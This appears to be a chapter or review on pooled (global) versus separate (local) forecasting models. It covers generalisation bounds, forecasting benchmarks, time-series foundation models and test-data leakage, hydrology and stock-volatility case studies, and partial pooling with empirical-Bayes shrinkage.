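### The equivalence of global and local forecasts

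Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved a general version of this idea. For any finite set of series, even dissimilar ones, some global algorithm can produce the same forecasts as any given local algorithm, and vice versa.

One direction is trivial, since a local algorithm can return the same function for every series. For the other direction, suppose no two histories are identical. A single function, such as a polynomial of high enough degree, can then map each history to the forecast from its local model. If two histories are identical, the local algorithm gives both series the same forecast because the history is its only input, so a single function can still match both forecasts.

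The proof does not extend to regression in general. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of predicting ice cream and umbrella sales from temperature. At a given temperature, the two products sell in different amounts, so no single function of temperature can predict both. Adding each product's own past sales to the inputs solves the problem.

The equivalence can also fail if the models use only recent values. Two series may have the same values over the last 12 months but differ before that. Local models fitted to each full series can have different coefficients and give different forecasts, while a global model with 12 lags must give both the same forecast. A global model may therefore need more lags than the local models it replaces.

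The proposition shows only that a suitable global function exists. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) point out in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* that finding it may not be easy. A global function that matches the local forecasts also has the same errors, so the result removes an objection to global models but does not show that they forecast better.

### Complexity and the number of series

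Montero-Manso and Hyndman's argument that global models can forecast better comes from a bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Suppose there are N independent series with n effective observations each, and each error is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the fitting procedure chooses among M possible functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ

average error on new data < average training error + √[(log M + log(2/δ))/(2nN)]

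For a global model, M is the number of functions it can represent, which does not depend on N. For local models, M is the number of combinations of functions across all the series. With three candidate functions per series, M is 3ᴺ, so log M grows in proportion to N and cancels the N in the denominator. Adding series therefore tightens the bound for the global model but not for the local ones.

For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 series with 100 effective observations each. A computer usually stores a coefficient in 64 bits, so a model with p coefficients has at most 2⁶⁴ᵖ versions. The square root is then 0.94 for local models with four coefficients per series and 0.07 for a global model with 25 coefficients in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.94 guarantees almost nothing, so the bound is useful only for comparing methods. The global model's bound would be as loose as the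 local models' if it had 4,000 coefficients, the same number as all the local models together.

The bound doesn't show how large the training error is, and the bias from pooling appears in that error. Local modeling fits the best function to each series, so with the same candidate functions, its average training error is never higher than a global model's. A global model with too few lags can have a tiny complexity term and still forecast badly. Comparing the two methods at 4,000 coefficients each is fair only if both fit the training data equally well.

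The bound also requires the series to be independent, so they can't share strong common shocks. It covers only the average over the set. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that for one series on its own, a local model from the same class has the better guarantee.

### Early benchmarks and simulations

To test the argument, Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted deliberately simple global models to standard forecasting datasets. On the 617 monthly series of the M1 competition, which cover several areas of the economy, a single autoregressive model with 25 lags beat three standard local methods (ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the theta method). It had 25 coefficients, compared with about 1,600 across all the ARIMA models. Adding the thirteenth lag reduced the error by almost 30%, which fits the rule for trend and season above.

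With enough lags, global linear models beat the local methods on nearly all the other datasets. The exceptions were a set of 72 series, most of them artificial, and a collection of American macroeconomic indicators. On two datasets of products that sell only occasionally, adding lags made the global model worse, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman had no good explanation for this.

A harder test combined all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, from hourly to yearly, into one set. The shortest series limited the global models to 12 lags. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error for forecasts one step ahead. This measure divides a method's error by that of a simple benchmark on past data.

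| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| ARIMA for each series | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing for each series | 0.764 |
| One linear model | 0.928 |
| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
| One neural network | 0.815 |
| One neural network per frequency | 0.763 |
| One neural network with frequency and other features as inputs | 0.760 |

Here the simplest global model did much worse than the local ones. The same network that had done worse than ARIMA performed about as well once its inputs included the frequency and statistical features of each series. The difference between 0.760 and 0.762 is too small to matter in practice.

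Local models generally had lower training errors than global ones in these experiments, but their errors rose more on new data, which is consistent with the bound. In another experiment, splitting the monthly M4 series at random into ten parts and fitting a linear model to each part improved the forecasts. Random parts are no more homogeneous than the full set, so the gain must have come from the additional coefficients.

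We can't know exactly how much the series in a real dataset differ, so Hewamalage and colleagues generated artificial ones from five known processes. The two linear processes were an autoregression on the last three values and a seasonal autoregression. The three nonlinear ones were a chaotic logistic map, a threshold model that switches between two autoregressions, and the Mackey–Glass equation. All series in a homogeneous dataset shared the same coefficients, while each of the 100 series in a heterogeneous dataset had its own.

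When the series were homogeneous, followed the three-lag process and had only 18 observations each, a pooled autoregression had an average percentage error of 17.7, compared with 19.5 for separate autoregressions. With 180 observations per series, the errors were almost equal, at 21.1 for the pooled model and 21.2 for the separate ones. The next table shows the errors for heterogeneous series with 180 to 600 observations each. A recurrent network processes a series step by step and carries information forward, while boosted trees add up many small decision trees.

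| Process | Separate linear models | Pooled linear model | Global recurrent network | Global boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-lag autoregression | 19.95 | 21.72 | 20.88 | 21.85 |
| Seasonal autoregression | 21.65 | 22.02 | 22.15 | 22.84 |
| Logistic map | 27.56 | 27.63 | 27.54 | 27.45 |
| Threshold model | 27.16 | 26.67 | 25.93 | 25.82 |
| Mackey–Glass | 10.87 | 11.95 | 6.76 | 9.59 |

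When the processes were linear and the coefficients differed, separate linear models did best, as expected with long records and the right model. On the three-lag process, a recurrent network with ten lags closed about half of the gap between the pooled model and the separate models. For the threshold and Mackey–Glass processes, flexible global models did best even though every series had different coefficients. Part of that gain comes from fitting nonlinear patterns, which the separate linear models could not do. But for the threshold process, separate models of the correct form had the highest error, 29.1, because 240 observations were too few to estimate them well.

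Hewamalage and colleagues also mixed four versions of the logistic map in one dataset and gave the global models a label showing which version each series came from. With the label, the recurrent network's error fell from 38.3 to 36.7 and the boosted trees' error fell from 37.4 to 37.1. The pooled linear model did not improve. In a linear model, a group label without interactions works like a fixed effect, which shifts the intercept but leaves every group with the same slopes.

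### Clusters of similar series

Another way to add flexibility is to sort the series into clusters and fit one global model to each cluster. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) compares clustering by statistical features, clustering by the distance between the series themselves, and random clustering.

Whether clustering helps depends on how the analyst forms the clusters. For example, the analyst could divide the same 50 groups, with a shared-slope error of 0.023 and a separate-slope error of 0.050, into five clusters of ten.

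| Basis for the clusters | Average squared error of the slopes |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.025 |
| The true slopes | 0.007 |
| The estimated slopes | 0.047 |

Clustering by estimated slopes puts together groups whose noise pushed their estimates in the same direction, so averaging within a cluster removes little of that noise. The result is almost as bad as fitting every group separately, even though the model has only five slopes. This is why Montero-Manso and Hyndman warn that choosing clusters from the data adds complexity that is not reflected in the number of clusters. The true slopes would give excellent clusters, but they are unknown. Traits measured independently of the outcome, such as a shop's location, avoid the problem.

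A series assigned to the wrong cluster also gets an unsuitable model. To reduce this risk, Godahewa and colleagues repeat the clustering with different numbers of clusters or different random starting points, fit new global models each time, and average the forecasts for each series. On eight public datasets, these ensembles were significantly more accurate than the standard global and local models.

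They also tested the "ensemble of specialists" from the method that won the M4 competition. It first assigns series at random to several global models. Each model then trains on the series it forecasts best in a validation period, and the process repeats until the average validation error starts to rise. The series are therefore grouped by forecast accuracy rather than by a separate measure of similarity.

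### Foundation models for time series

Since about 2023, researchers have taken pooling much further with time-series foundation models. Each is a large network trained once on a very mixed collection of series, such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales. It can then forecast a new series without any change to its parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

Most of these models adapt to a series through attention, a calculation that Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, compare with ordinary autoregression. The model divides the history into short pieces and converts each into lists of numbers. In the simplest version, the weight on piece i is

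exp(q′kᵢ/√d)/Σⱼ exp(q′kⱼ/√d)

where q comes from the latest piece, kᵢ comes from piece i, and d is the length of both lists. The forecast is a transformed average of the pieces with these weights. An autoregression applies the same weights to every history. With attention, training fixes the formulas for q and k, but the weights themselves depend on the history. A series with a weekly cycle can give most weight to the same day last week, and a trending series to the last few days.

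Most models also rescale each series using its own past. *t0*, the model in Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation, then converts the forecast back to the original units. This removes differences in level and scale, so the network doesn't have to represent them. The model also accepts inputs with known future values, such as planned promotions. Since the history contains both promotions and sales, the network can in principle infer how strongly a particular shop's sales respond to promotions. Adding such inputs raised the smaller *t0* model's skill score by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks.

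Some theorists interpret this kind of adaptation as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the history updates expectations formed during training. Chen and Wang caution that the existing proofs rest on specific assumptions about tasks and examples, which a single series may not satisfy if its behaviour changes over time.

Foundation models now lead the main forecasting benchmarks. GIFT-Eval covers 97 tasks and scores probabilistic forecasts relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Lower scores are better. Chen and Wang report these results from July 2026.

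| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 0.485 |
| TimesFM-2.5, zero-shot | 0.490 |
| Moirai-2.0, zero-shot | 0.516 |
| N-BEATS, a neural network | 0.816 |
| DeepAR, a neural network | 0.853 |
| ARIMA for each series | 0.912 |

By September, the larger *t0* model had reached 0.474, placing it third and within 4% of the best zero-shot model. The gap to ARIMA is far larger than any in the 2021 benchmarks, but pooling is not the only difference, because the foundation models also have different architectures and far more training data.

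Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six foundation models partly on recent data outside the known training collections. On hourly electricity use in Poland, the best had errors of about 4% at 12 hours ahead, compared with 14% for ARIMA, and 6.4% at four weeks ahead, compared with 19%. The ARIMA model had a fixed specification, so a local model designed around daily and weekly cycles might have come closer.

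Chronos-2's error fell from 6.7% to 4.4% when it had 624 hours of Polish data instead of 120, as expected if the model uses the longer history to adapt to the series. But on an American stock index fund, the foundation models did no better one day ahead than a random walk with drift, a forecast equal to the latest price plus a small trend.

Models with accurate point forecasts could still produce unreliable intervals. On second-by-second traffic counts, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained close to 80% of outcomes ten seconds ahead but missed about 93% of them 30 minutes ahead. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed close to the intended coverage at all horizons. These data came from one road junction over about two hours, so they are weak evidence about traffic in general.

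*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for small local models, using two years of daily electricity consumption from a single home. A network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained only on this home, had a mean absolute error of 4.28. TimesFM, with about 500 million parameters and additional training on the same data, had an error of 4.49. But TiRex, the best foundation model in a zero-shot test with the same history length and horizon, had an error of 3.78 without any training on this home. If the errors are on the same scale, it beat the small network. Two years of data also contain few independent 128-day periods to forecast, so the study cannot settle which approach is better for households.

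### Leaked test data

Benchmark scores can overstate how well foundation models perform if the models were trained on the test data or closely related data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 models and identified 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never been used to train any model. Overlaps are hard to find because repositories rename, rescale and shorten the same data. One electricity dataset, for example, appears under three names.

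Leakage can also happen when the test series is absent from the training data. If a model trains on German share prices through the crash of early 2020, it can learn a pattern that helps it forecast American prices for the same weeks. A local model trained only on a series' own past lacks this advantage.

An experiment with public transport in Madrid shows how large the effect can be. Researchers withheld all metro data and trained two models on bus, road and train data. The first model's training data ended before the test period, while the second's continued through it. The second model's error on the metro data was 43% lower (248 compared with 439). The series were highly correlated, so this is close to a worst case.

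To test a weaker signal, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues trained a small network on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and withheld the S&P 500. Extending the training data for the seven indices through 2020 reduced the average error for the S&P 500 up to the start of May from about 217 to 190, but made no difference to accuracy after that. The longer data helped during the crash in eight of ten runs, which suggests a real but modest effect in this one episode.

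For the GIFT-Eval results above, Chen and Wang found no leakage reported in the records submitted with the pretrained models, but nobody has independently checked all the training data. The results on Polish electricity make it unlikely that leakage explains the whole advantage of foundation models. Even there, indirect leakage is possible if a model's training data included neighbouring countries' electricity use in the same months.

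Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues propose two requirements for a clean comparison. The test series must be new, so that no model could have trained on them, and every test observation must come after the last observation used to train any of the models. A retailer can meet both by testing on its own unpublished sales from the months after that last training observation.

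## Forecasting cases: river basins and stock volatility

Hydrologists and financial economists often have hundreds of groups with similar records, so they can fit pooled and separate models to the same data and compare their predictions for years not used in fitting. In the cases below, separate linear models predict water storage in river basins better than a pooled one, but neural networks trained on many basins predict river flow better than separate models. For stock volatility, pooled and separate models perform almost equally well as long as they are simple.

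### Water storage in 515 basins

Terrestrial water storage is all the water on and below the land surface, including snow, soil moisture and groundwater. Hydrologists predicted its monthly level in 515 basins around the world, training their models on 2003–2015 and testing them on 2016–2020. They used two versions of the same dataset. The first comes from a computer simulation of the land surface. The second also incorporates satellite observations, so it reflects the effects of human activities such as pumping groundwater for irrigation.

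The hydrologists standardised each basin's data. Of their linear model's 60 inputs, 48 are the values of precipitation, temperature, leaf area and surface soil moisture for the current month and the 11 before it. The other 12 are 11 indicators for the calendar month and a linear time trend. Past storage is not an input. They fitted this model to each basin separately and then once to all basins together. They also trained two neural networks on all basins. One is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory cells, and the other is a temporal fusion transformer, which combines an LSTM with attention.

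On the simulated version, the separate linear models were significantly more accurate than each of the three global models on four of the five measures. The exception was bias, where the separate models had no significant advantage and the transformer did better. The other four measures included the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the observations. An NSE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Overall, the transformer came second, the LSTM third and the pooled linear model last.

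All the models did worse on the satellite version. The pooled linear model did worst overall. The separate linear models still did best, but their lead over the transformer was small. The transformer did slightly better on two of the five measures, though those differences could be due to chance.

To explain why the pooled linear model failed, the hydrologists drew a boxplot of each coefficient across the 515 separate models and marked the pooled value with a dot. The boxes were wide, and the hydrologists concluded that the relation between weather and storage varies so much that a single set of coefficients is badly biased for individual basins, and that this bias outweighs the gain from more data.

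### Noise in the basin coefficients

The boxplots are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be right. Each separate model has only about 145 months to estimate 60 coefficients, because the first 11 months serve only as history. Suppose the inputs explain 80% of the variation in storage, so that the noise variance σ² is 0.2 in standardised units. If the inputs were uncorrelated, each coefficient would have a sampling standard deviation of about 0.05. But the inputs are correlated, because temperature is seasonal and each month's soil moisture resembles the previous month's. If the other inputs explain 90% of an input's variation, the standard deviation of its coefficient rises to 0.15, and its box would be 0.2 wide even if every basin had the same true coefficient. Subtracting the sampling variance, as described earlier, would show how much of the spread in each box comes from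 real differences between basins.

The accuracy on held-out years is stronger evidence, as a rough calculation that is not part of the study shows. By the textbook formula from earlier, kσ²/(n − k − 1), estimating 60 coefficients from 145 months adds about 0.7σ² to a separate model's squared error. The pooled model has almost 75,000 rows, so estimation adds close to nothing to its error. Its squared error can therefore be larger than the separate model's only if its bias adds more than about 0.7σ², which in the example is 14% of the total variation in storage.

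The true threshold is probably higher. Storage changes slowly, so the noise is probably autocorrelated, which makes separate estimates less precise. The hydrologists also fitted their models by minimising absolute errors, which gives noisier coefficients than least squares when the noise is normally distributed.

A further experiment suggests that estimation error did hurt the separate models. The hydrologists varied the weather history from 6 to 18 months, and each extra month adds four coefficients. The last column uses the same textbook formula.

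| Months of weather history | Inputs | Usable months per basin | Approximate estimation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 151 | 0.3σ² |
| 9 | 48 | 148 | 0.5σ² |
| 12 | 60 | 145 | 0.7σ² |
| 15 | 72 | 142 | 1.0σ² |
| 18 | 84 | 139 | 1.6σ² |

The separate models became significantly less accurate as the history lengthened from 9 to 18 months on the simulated version, and from 12 to 18 months on the satellite version. The accuracy of the two networks changed little with a longer history, but they were still no more accurate than the separate models at most lengths.

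The simulated version also favors separate models for a reason that may not apply elsewhere. A computer calculated the storage figures from weather data using fixed equations, so they contain no measurement error, and σ² is mostly the variation that a linear formula fails to capture. A small σ² lowers the variance of the separate estimates.

### Which coefficients matter

A better score on held-out data shows that the differences between basins matter in total, but not which of the 60 coefficients are responsible. The time trend is an obvious candidate, because every month of the test period lies outside the range of the training data. The average squared distance from the middle of the training period is about six times as large in the test years as in training, so a wrong trend adds about six times as much squared error. In the example with σ² = 0.2, trend coefficients with a standard deviation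 of only 0.15 across basins would cancel the advantage of pooling, even if the other 59 coefficients were identical.

The trend probably explains a good part of the result on the satellite version. Storage falls significantly over time in 201 of the 515 basins, often because people pump out groundwater. Removing the transformer's time stamp raised its average root mean squared error in these basins from 49 to 60, and its average bias from 25 to 41.

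The trend is a less likely explanation for the result on the simulated version. An error in the trend moves all the predictions for 2016–2020 up or down by a similar amount, so nearly all of it would appear as bias. But bias was the only measure on which the separate models had no significant advantage on that version. The pooled model did especially badly on correlation, which depends on the timing of rises and falls, so the monthly indicators and the weather coefficients are more likely causes. For instance, the pooled model uses the same January coefficient for basins in both hemispheres.

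A model between the two extremes, which was not among the four compared, could settle the question. It would give each basin its own intercept, trend and monthly pattern, but share the 48 weather coefficients across basins. With 13 coefficients per basin, its estimation error would be about 0.1σ². If it predicted as well as the separate models, most of the spread in their weather coefficients would be noise or unimportant for prediction.

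The hydrologists also trained random forests and boosted trees on each basin. These mostly did worse than the separate linear models, especially where storage in the test years differed from the training years, so fitting each basin separately was not enough by itself to give good predictions. In forecasts of storage up to six months ahead, the separate linear models were the most accurate for the first three months and the global transformer was the most accurate after that.

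### River flow

For river flow, the best results have come from pooling. In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) trained a single LSTM on daily data from 531 American basins to predict each day's flow from 270 days of weather. One version also received 27 fixed descriptors of each basin's climate, vegetation, soil and terrain. They trained on data from 1999–2008 and tested on the ten years before. Each row of the table is based on the averaged predictions of eight networks with different random starting values.

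| Global network | Mean NSE | Median NSE | Basins with NSE of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, weather only | 0.49 | 0.64 | 20 |
| LSTM, weather and descriptors | 0.72 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Entity-aware LSTM, weather and descriptors | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2 |

Without descriptors, the network can distinguish basins only by their weather, and in 20 of them its predictions are no better than using the basin's mean flow. Adding the descriptors nearly eliminates these failures.

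The entity-aware LSTM makes it easier to trace how a shared network can respond differently in different basins. Each of its 256 memory cells is updated every day by the rule

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + i gₜ

where c is the content of the cell, f is the share of the old content that remains, and g is new information from the weather. The number i lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the new information enters the cell. It depends only on the basin's descriptors, so it stays fixed over time. Two basins with the same weather can therefore use different cells, although every weight in the network is shared. The formulas for i have 7,168 parameters, about 13 for each basin in the data.

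Performance also depends on how training weights the basins. Ordinary squared error gives most weight to wet basins with large flows. Kratzert and colleagues also tried dividing each basin's squared error by roughly the variance of its flow. For single networks without descriptors, this raised the mean NSE from 0.24 to 0.39 and left the median at about 0.6, so the improvement came mainly from the basins with the worst predictions.

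They then compared the networks with conventional hydrological models, which calculate flow from equations for processes such as snowmelt and soil drainage. Two of these models used the same formulas in every basin to turn descriptors into parameters. On the 447 basins that every model covered, their median NSEs were 0.31 and 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the entity-aware network. The benefit of descriptors evidently depends on how well the shared model uses them.

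The network also beat hydrological models calibrated to each basin individually. These are harder to beat than hydrological models calibrated to many basins at once, which are usually less accurate. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling, because the network and the hydrological models are different kinds of model.

In *The data synergy effects of time-series deep learning models in hydrology*, Fang, Kifer and colleagues (2021) divided the United States into regions with similar climate, soils and vegetation, then trained one LSTM on each region and another on the whole country. For river flow, the national network had a median NSE of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the regional ones, and was more accurate in 81% of the basins. For soil moisture, it had a lower error at 87% of locations. The regional networks already pool the basins within a region, so the comparison shows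 the benefit of pooling more widely. In one region, the national network's errors varied so much that Fang and colleagues would have preferred the regional one.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the extra data should come from similar places. For soil moisture, adding data from very different regions helped more than adding data from close neighbours, but much of this was due to quantity, because there are more distant places than near ones. When they added equal amounts, the differences became much smaller. For river flow, the pattern was less regular, and in three regions accuracy fell when data from more distant regions replaced data from close neighbours. They suggest that important inputs, such as the layout of underground aquifers, are missing for river flow, and they warn against assuming that pooling always helps.

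Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019), in *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, measured how the entity-aware LSTM improves with more data. They trained it on 13 to 531 basins and on three, six or nine years of data. Their overall error measure, which is zero for perfect predictions, fell from 0.58 with the smallest training set to 0.30 with the largest. The best length of weather history rose from 10 days to 365. With little data, the network could not use a long history, even though snow and groundwater affect flow for months. Gauch and colleagues did not train networks on single basins because they considered the earlier evidence against doing so conclusive.

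### Why storage and flow give different answers

The separate models in the two cases need very different amounts of data. A linear model for water storage has 61 coefficients including the intercept, and 145 months are enough to estimate them, though not very well. The entity-aware LSTM has about 200,000 parameters, and a single basin provides 3,288 days of training data, while all 531 basins together provide 1.7 million. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much data a neural network needs, because training methods such as early stopping limit how closely it fits the data. But a network trained on one basin's record has few examples from which to learn the effects of snow, soil and drought.

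A linear model would be much less suitable for daily flow than for monthly basin storage, because the same rainfall can produce hardly any flow from dry soil and a flood from saturated soil. Monthly storage averaged over a whole basin responds more smoothly, so a flexible network has less room to improve on a linear model.

The networks for water storage also had much less data, with 55,620 monthly rows across all basins. The hydrologists switched to daily inputs to test whether this was the problem, which gave them 375,435 rows. The networks still did not beat the separate linear models, though the LSTM came closer on the simulated version. The test is not decisive, because the target was a 30-day average and the rows came from the same years, so many rows overlapped and the amount of information grew by much less than the number of rows.

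The descriptors may also account for more of the differences in river flow than in storage. Kratzert and colleagues used basins chosen for little human influence, where climate, soil and terrain should explain much of the variation in how rivers respond. The storage data include basins where irrigation drives the trend, and none of the linear model's inputs measures pumping. A separate trend coefficient for each basin can partly stand in for the missing input, as long as the decline continues at the same pace. This fits the exception Fang and colleagues make for problems where critical inputs are missing.

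No experiment separates these explanations, and the studies of river flow did not include a linear model for each basin. Together, the results don't support a general rule for hydrology. Someone who needs a flexible network has good reason to train it on many basins, but should still compare it with a simple model fitted to each basin.

### Stock volatility

Volatility measures how much a stock's price fluctuates. Researchers often calculate a day's realised volatility by adding up squared returns over short intervals, such as five minutes. A popular forecasting model, the heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR), has only four coefficients:

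next day = c + β₁ × today + β₂ × past week's average + β₃ × past month's average + noise

where the volatilities are usually in logarithms.

In *HARd to Beat*, Audrino and Chassot (2024) fitted this model to 1,445 American stocks, both separately for each stock and pooled across stocks. They re-estimated it every day on the previous 630 trading days and tested it from January 2022 to late 2023. In *Do Better Volatility Forecasts Lead to Better Portfolios?*, Wade (2026) used weekly volatility for 465 large American stocks, with training data from 2015 to 2022 and 103 test weeks in 2024 and 2025. In *Volatility Forecasting with Machine Learning and Intraday Commonality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 93 large stocks with a test period from July 2015 to June 2021. They re-estimated their models once a year on all earlier data.

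The table shows mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a row. The VIX is an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the whole stock market.

| Study | Model | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audrino and Chassot | HAR, daily | 0.425 | 0.428 |
| Audrino and Chassot | HAR with VIX, daily | 0.419 | 0.426 |
| Wade | HAR, weekly | 0.0329 | 0.0331 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HAR, daily | 0.269 | 0.269 |
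| Zhang and colleagues | Linear model with 21 daily lags | 0.263 | 0.260 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Boosted trees, daily | 0.358 | 0.268 |

Pooling hardly changes the accuracy of the plain HAR model. Separate models have an error about 0.7% lower in the first study and 0.6% lower in the second, and the errors are equal in the third. Audrino and Chassot also report a loss that penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. The separate models' advantage is larger on that measure, with a loss of 0.333 compared with 0.346 for the pooled model.

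The near-ties are informative because the separate estimates are precise. With four coefficients and 630 days, estimation error should add only about 0.6% to the squared error, or 0.003. The pooled model avoids this added error, but its squared error is still 0.003 higher, so its bias adds roughly 0.006, or a little over 1% of the noise variance. This rough calculation ignores changes in the market over time. With only 20 observations per stock, a tie would be compatible with much larger differences between stocks.

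The case for pooling is stronger when models have more coefficients. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the same textbook formula puts the error from estimating coefficients at about 0.001 for a separate HAR model and 0.004 for a separate model with 21 lags. If pooling adds a bias of about 0.001 in both cases, the pooled and separate HAR models should have equal errors, and the pooled 21-lag model should have an error 0.003 lower than the separate one. The table shows both results, but its errors are rounded to three decimals, so the match may be partly luck.

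Boosted trees, which can fit far more complicated patterns, gained the most from pooling, which cut their error by 25%. Here too, flexible models need data from many groups. But pooling only brought the trees' error down to that of the simple HAR model. Pooled neural networks, with errors of 0.260 and 0.261, did no better than the pooled linear model with 21 lags. The networks did better only at shorter horizons, where there are many more observations. For volatility over the next ten minutes, their errors were about 0.95, compared with 1.01 for both the pooled and the separate linear models with individual lags.

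Short records favour pooling even for a small model. Ammon and Heinz (2026), in *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection*, forecast monthly volatility for about 445 stocks at a time, with only 120 months of data for each. They used the forecasts to build portfolios with the lowest possible risk, then measured how much the portfolios' returns varied from 1990 to early 2025.

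| Coefficients shared by | Annualised volatility of the portfolio |
|---|---|
| No stocks (separate models) | 9.78% |
| Stocks in the same industry | 9.27% |
| All stocks | 9.13% |

Full pooling was significantly better than either alternative. When Ammon and Heinz allowed only positive holdings, the ranking was the same but the differences were smaller. But portfolio risk measures forecast accuracy only indirectly. A minimum-risk portfolio puts the most money into stocks with low forecast volatility, so forecasts that are too low probably hurt it most.

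### Shared dynamics after scaling

The stocks in these studies do not all have the same volatility. Ammon and Heinz first take logarithms, so that a stock which is always twice as volatile as another differs from it by a constant. They then subtract each stock's own mean, which removes the constant. The stocks share only two coefficients, a and b, which describe how a shock fades:

vₜ = a vₜ₋₁ + b εₜ₋₁ + εₜ

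Here v is the stock's log volatility minus its mean, and ε is the new shock. Adding the stock's mean back to a forecast and exponentiating gives the predicted volatility. The pooled model therefore still contains one estimate for each stock, its mean.

The HAR model does much of this scaling automatically. Its inputs are the stock's own past volatilities, so a stock with twice the volatility has inputs twice as large, and the same slopes give a forecast about twice as high. This may be why pooling worsens forecasts so little in Wade's study, which uses volatility without taking logarithms.

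As with the basins, sampling error alone can make similar stocks look different. If every stock's volatility followed a simple autoregression with a coefficient of 0.7, estimates from 120 months of data would range from roughly 0.5 to 0.9 across 445 stocks. With a coefficient of 0.5, 6% of a shock remains after four months, compared with two thirds at 0.9.

Groups can have different slopes even after scaling. The hydrologists also standardised every basin, but basins can still differ in how long rain stays in the ground, when snow melts and whether farmers pump out groundwater. After scaling, the volatility model relates each series only to its own recent past, and this relation appears to be similar for most large stocks.

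Two stocks can also have the same a and b without moving together, since their shocks may be unrelated. Ammon and Heinz show that if the shocks have a common part, such as market-wide news, the pooled model allows some stocks to react to it more strongly than others. It requires only that the reactions fade at the same rate.

Using other stocks' current volatility as an input can help even when sharing coefficients does not. When Zhang and colleagues added the average volatility of all stocks to their pooled HAR model, its daily error fell from 0.269 to 0.257, whereas pooling the coefficients had made no difference. Audrino and Chassot found that adding the VIX lowered the error by 0.006 for separate models but by only 0.002 for the pooled model. Stocks probably differ more in how they relate to the market than in how their own shocks fade, so an analyst could share the coefficients on a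 stock's own past across stocks and estimate a separate market coefficient for each.

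## Partial pooling and combined forecasts

Sharing some coefficients across stocks and estimating the others separately still requires an all-or-nothing choice for each coefficient. Partial pooling instead sets each group's coefficient to a weighted average of the group's own estimate and the mean across all groups. The weights depend on τ² and v, the two variances that also determine the break-even point.

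### The weight on a group's own estimate

Suppose there are so many groups that we know the average slope β̄. Group i's own estimate bᵢ is its true slope plus a sampling error with variance v. The partially pooled estimate is

wbᵢ + (1 − w)β̄

A fraction w of the sampling error remains, and the estimate misses a fraction 1 − w of the group's true distance from the average. The expected squared error is therefore

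w²v + (1 − w)²τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wv = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is

w = τ²/(τ² + v)

and the error at this weight is wv. The weight equals the share of the observed spread that comes from true differences, the quantity that I² estimates. The table continues the example with τ = 0.15 and 50 groups.

| Observations per group | Weight on own estimate | Separate error | Pooled error | Partially pooled error |
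|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.0070 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.022 | 0.0023 |

At n = 20, the weight on a group's own estimate is 0.0225/0.0725 = 0.31. If the average slope is 0.2 and the group's own estimate is 0.5, the partially pooled slope is 0.29. With 100 observations, the weight is 0.69 and the partially pooled slope is 0.41. The gain over the better of the two simple methods is largest at the break-even point, where partial pooling halves the error, and shrinks on either side of it.

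For the coffee shops, with τ² = 4 and v = 8, the best weight on each shop's own slope is one third, rather than the arbitrary half used at the start. This weight changes the separate slopes of −4, −11 and −15 to −8, −10.3 and −11.7, close to the true −8, −10 and −12. But an analyst with only nine observations could not have known this weight.

Partial pooling also harms fewer groups than full pooling. At n = 20, only groups more than about two standard deviations from the average would do better with their own estimates. That is about two groups in 50, compared with seven under full pooling.

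### When the heterogeneity is unknown

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the average slope, τ² and v from the data and put them into the formula. Even fairly large mistakes in the weight matter little, because a weight that is off by e adds only e²(τ² + v) to the error. At n = 20, any weight between 0 and 0.62 beats both the pooled and the separate slopes. The earlier 95% interval for τ² did not show which of those two was better, but it corresponds to weights from 0.01 to 0.56, all of which beat both.

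With very few groups, the mistakes can be larger. The estimate of τ² from the three coffee shops is 23, which implies a weight of 0.74. The resulting slopes have an average squared error of 3.2, a little worse than the pooled slope's 2.7 but much better than the separate slopes' 8.7.

Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that shrinkage can help without any assumption about how the true values are distributed. In the version that shrinks towards the groups' own average, the weight on bᵢ is

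1 − (N − 3)v/Σ(bⱼ − b̄)²

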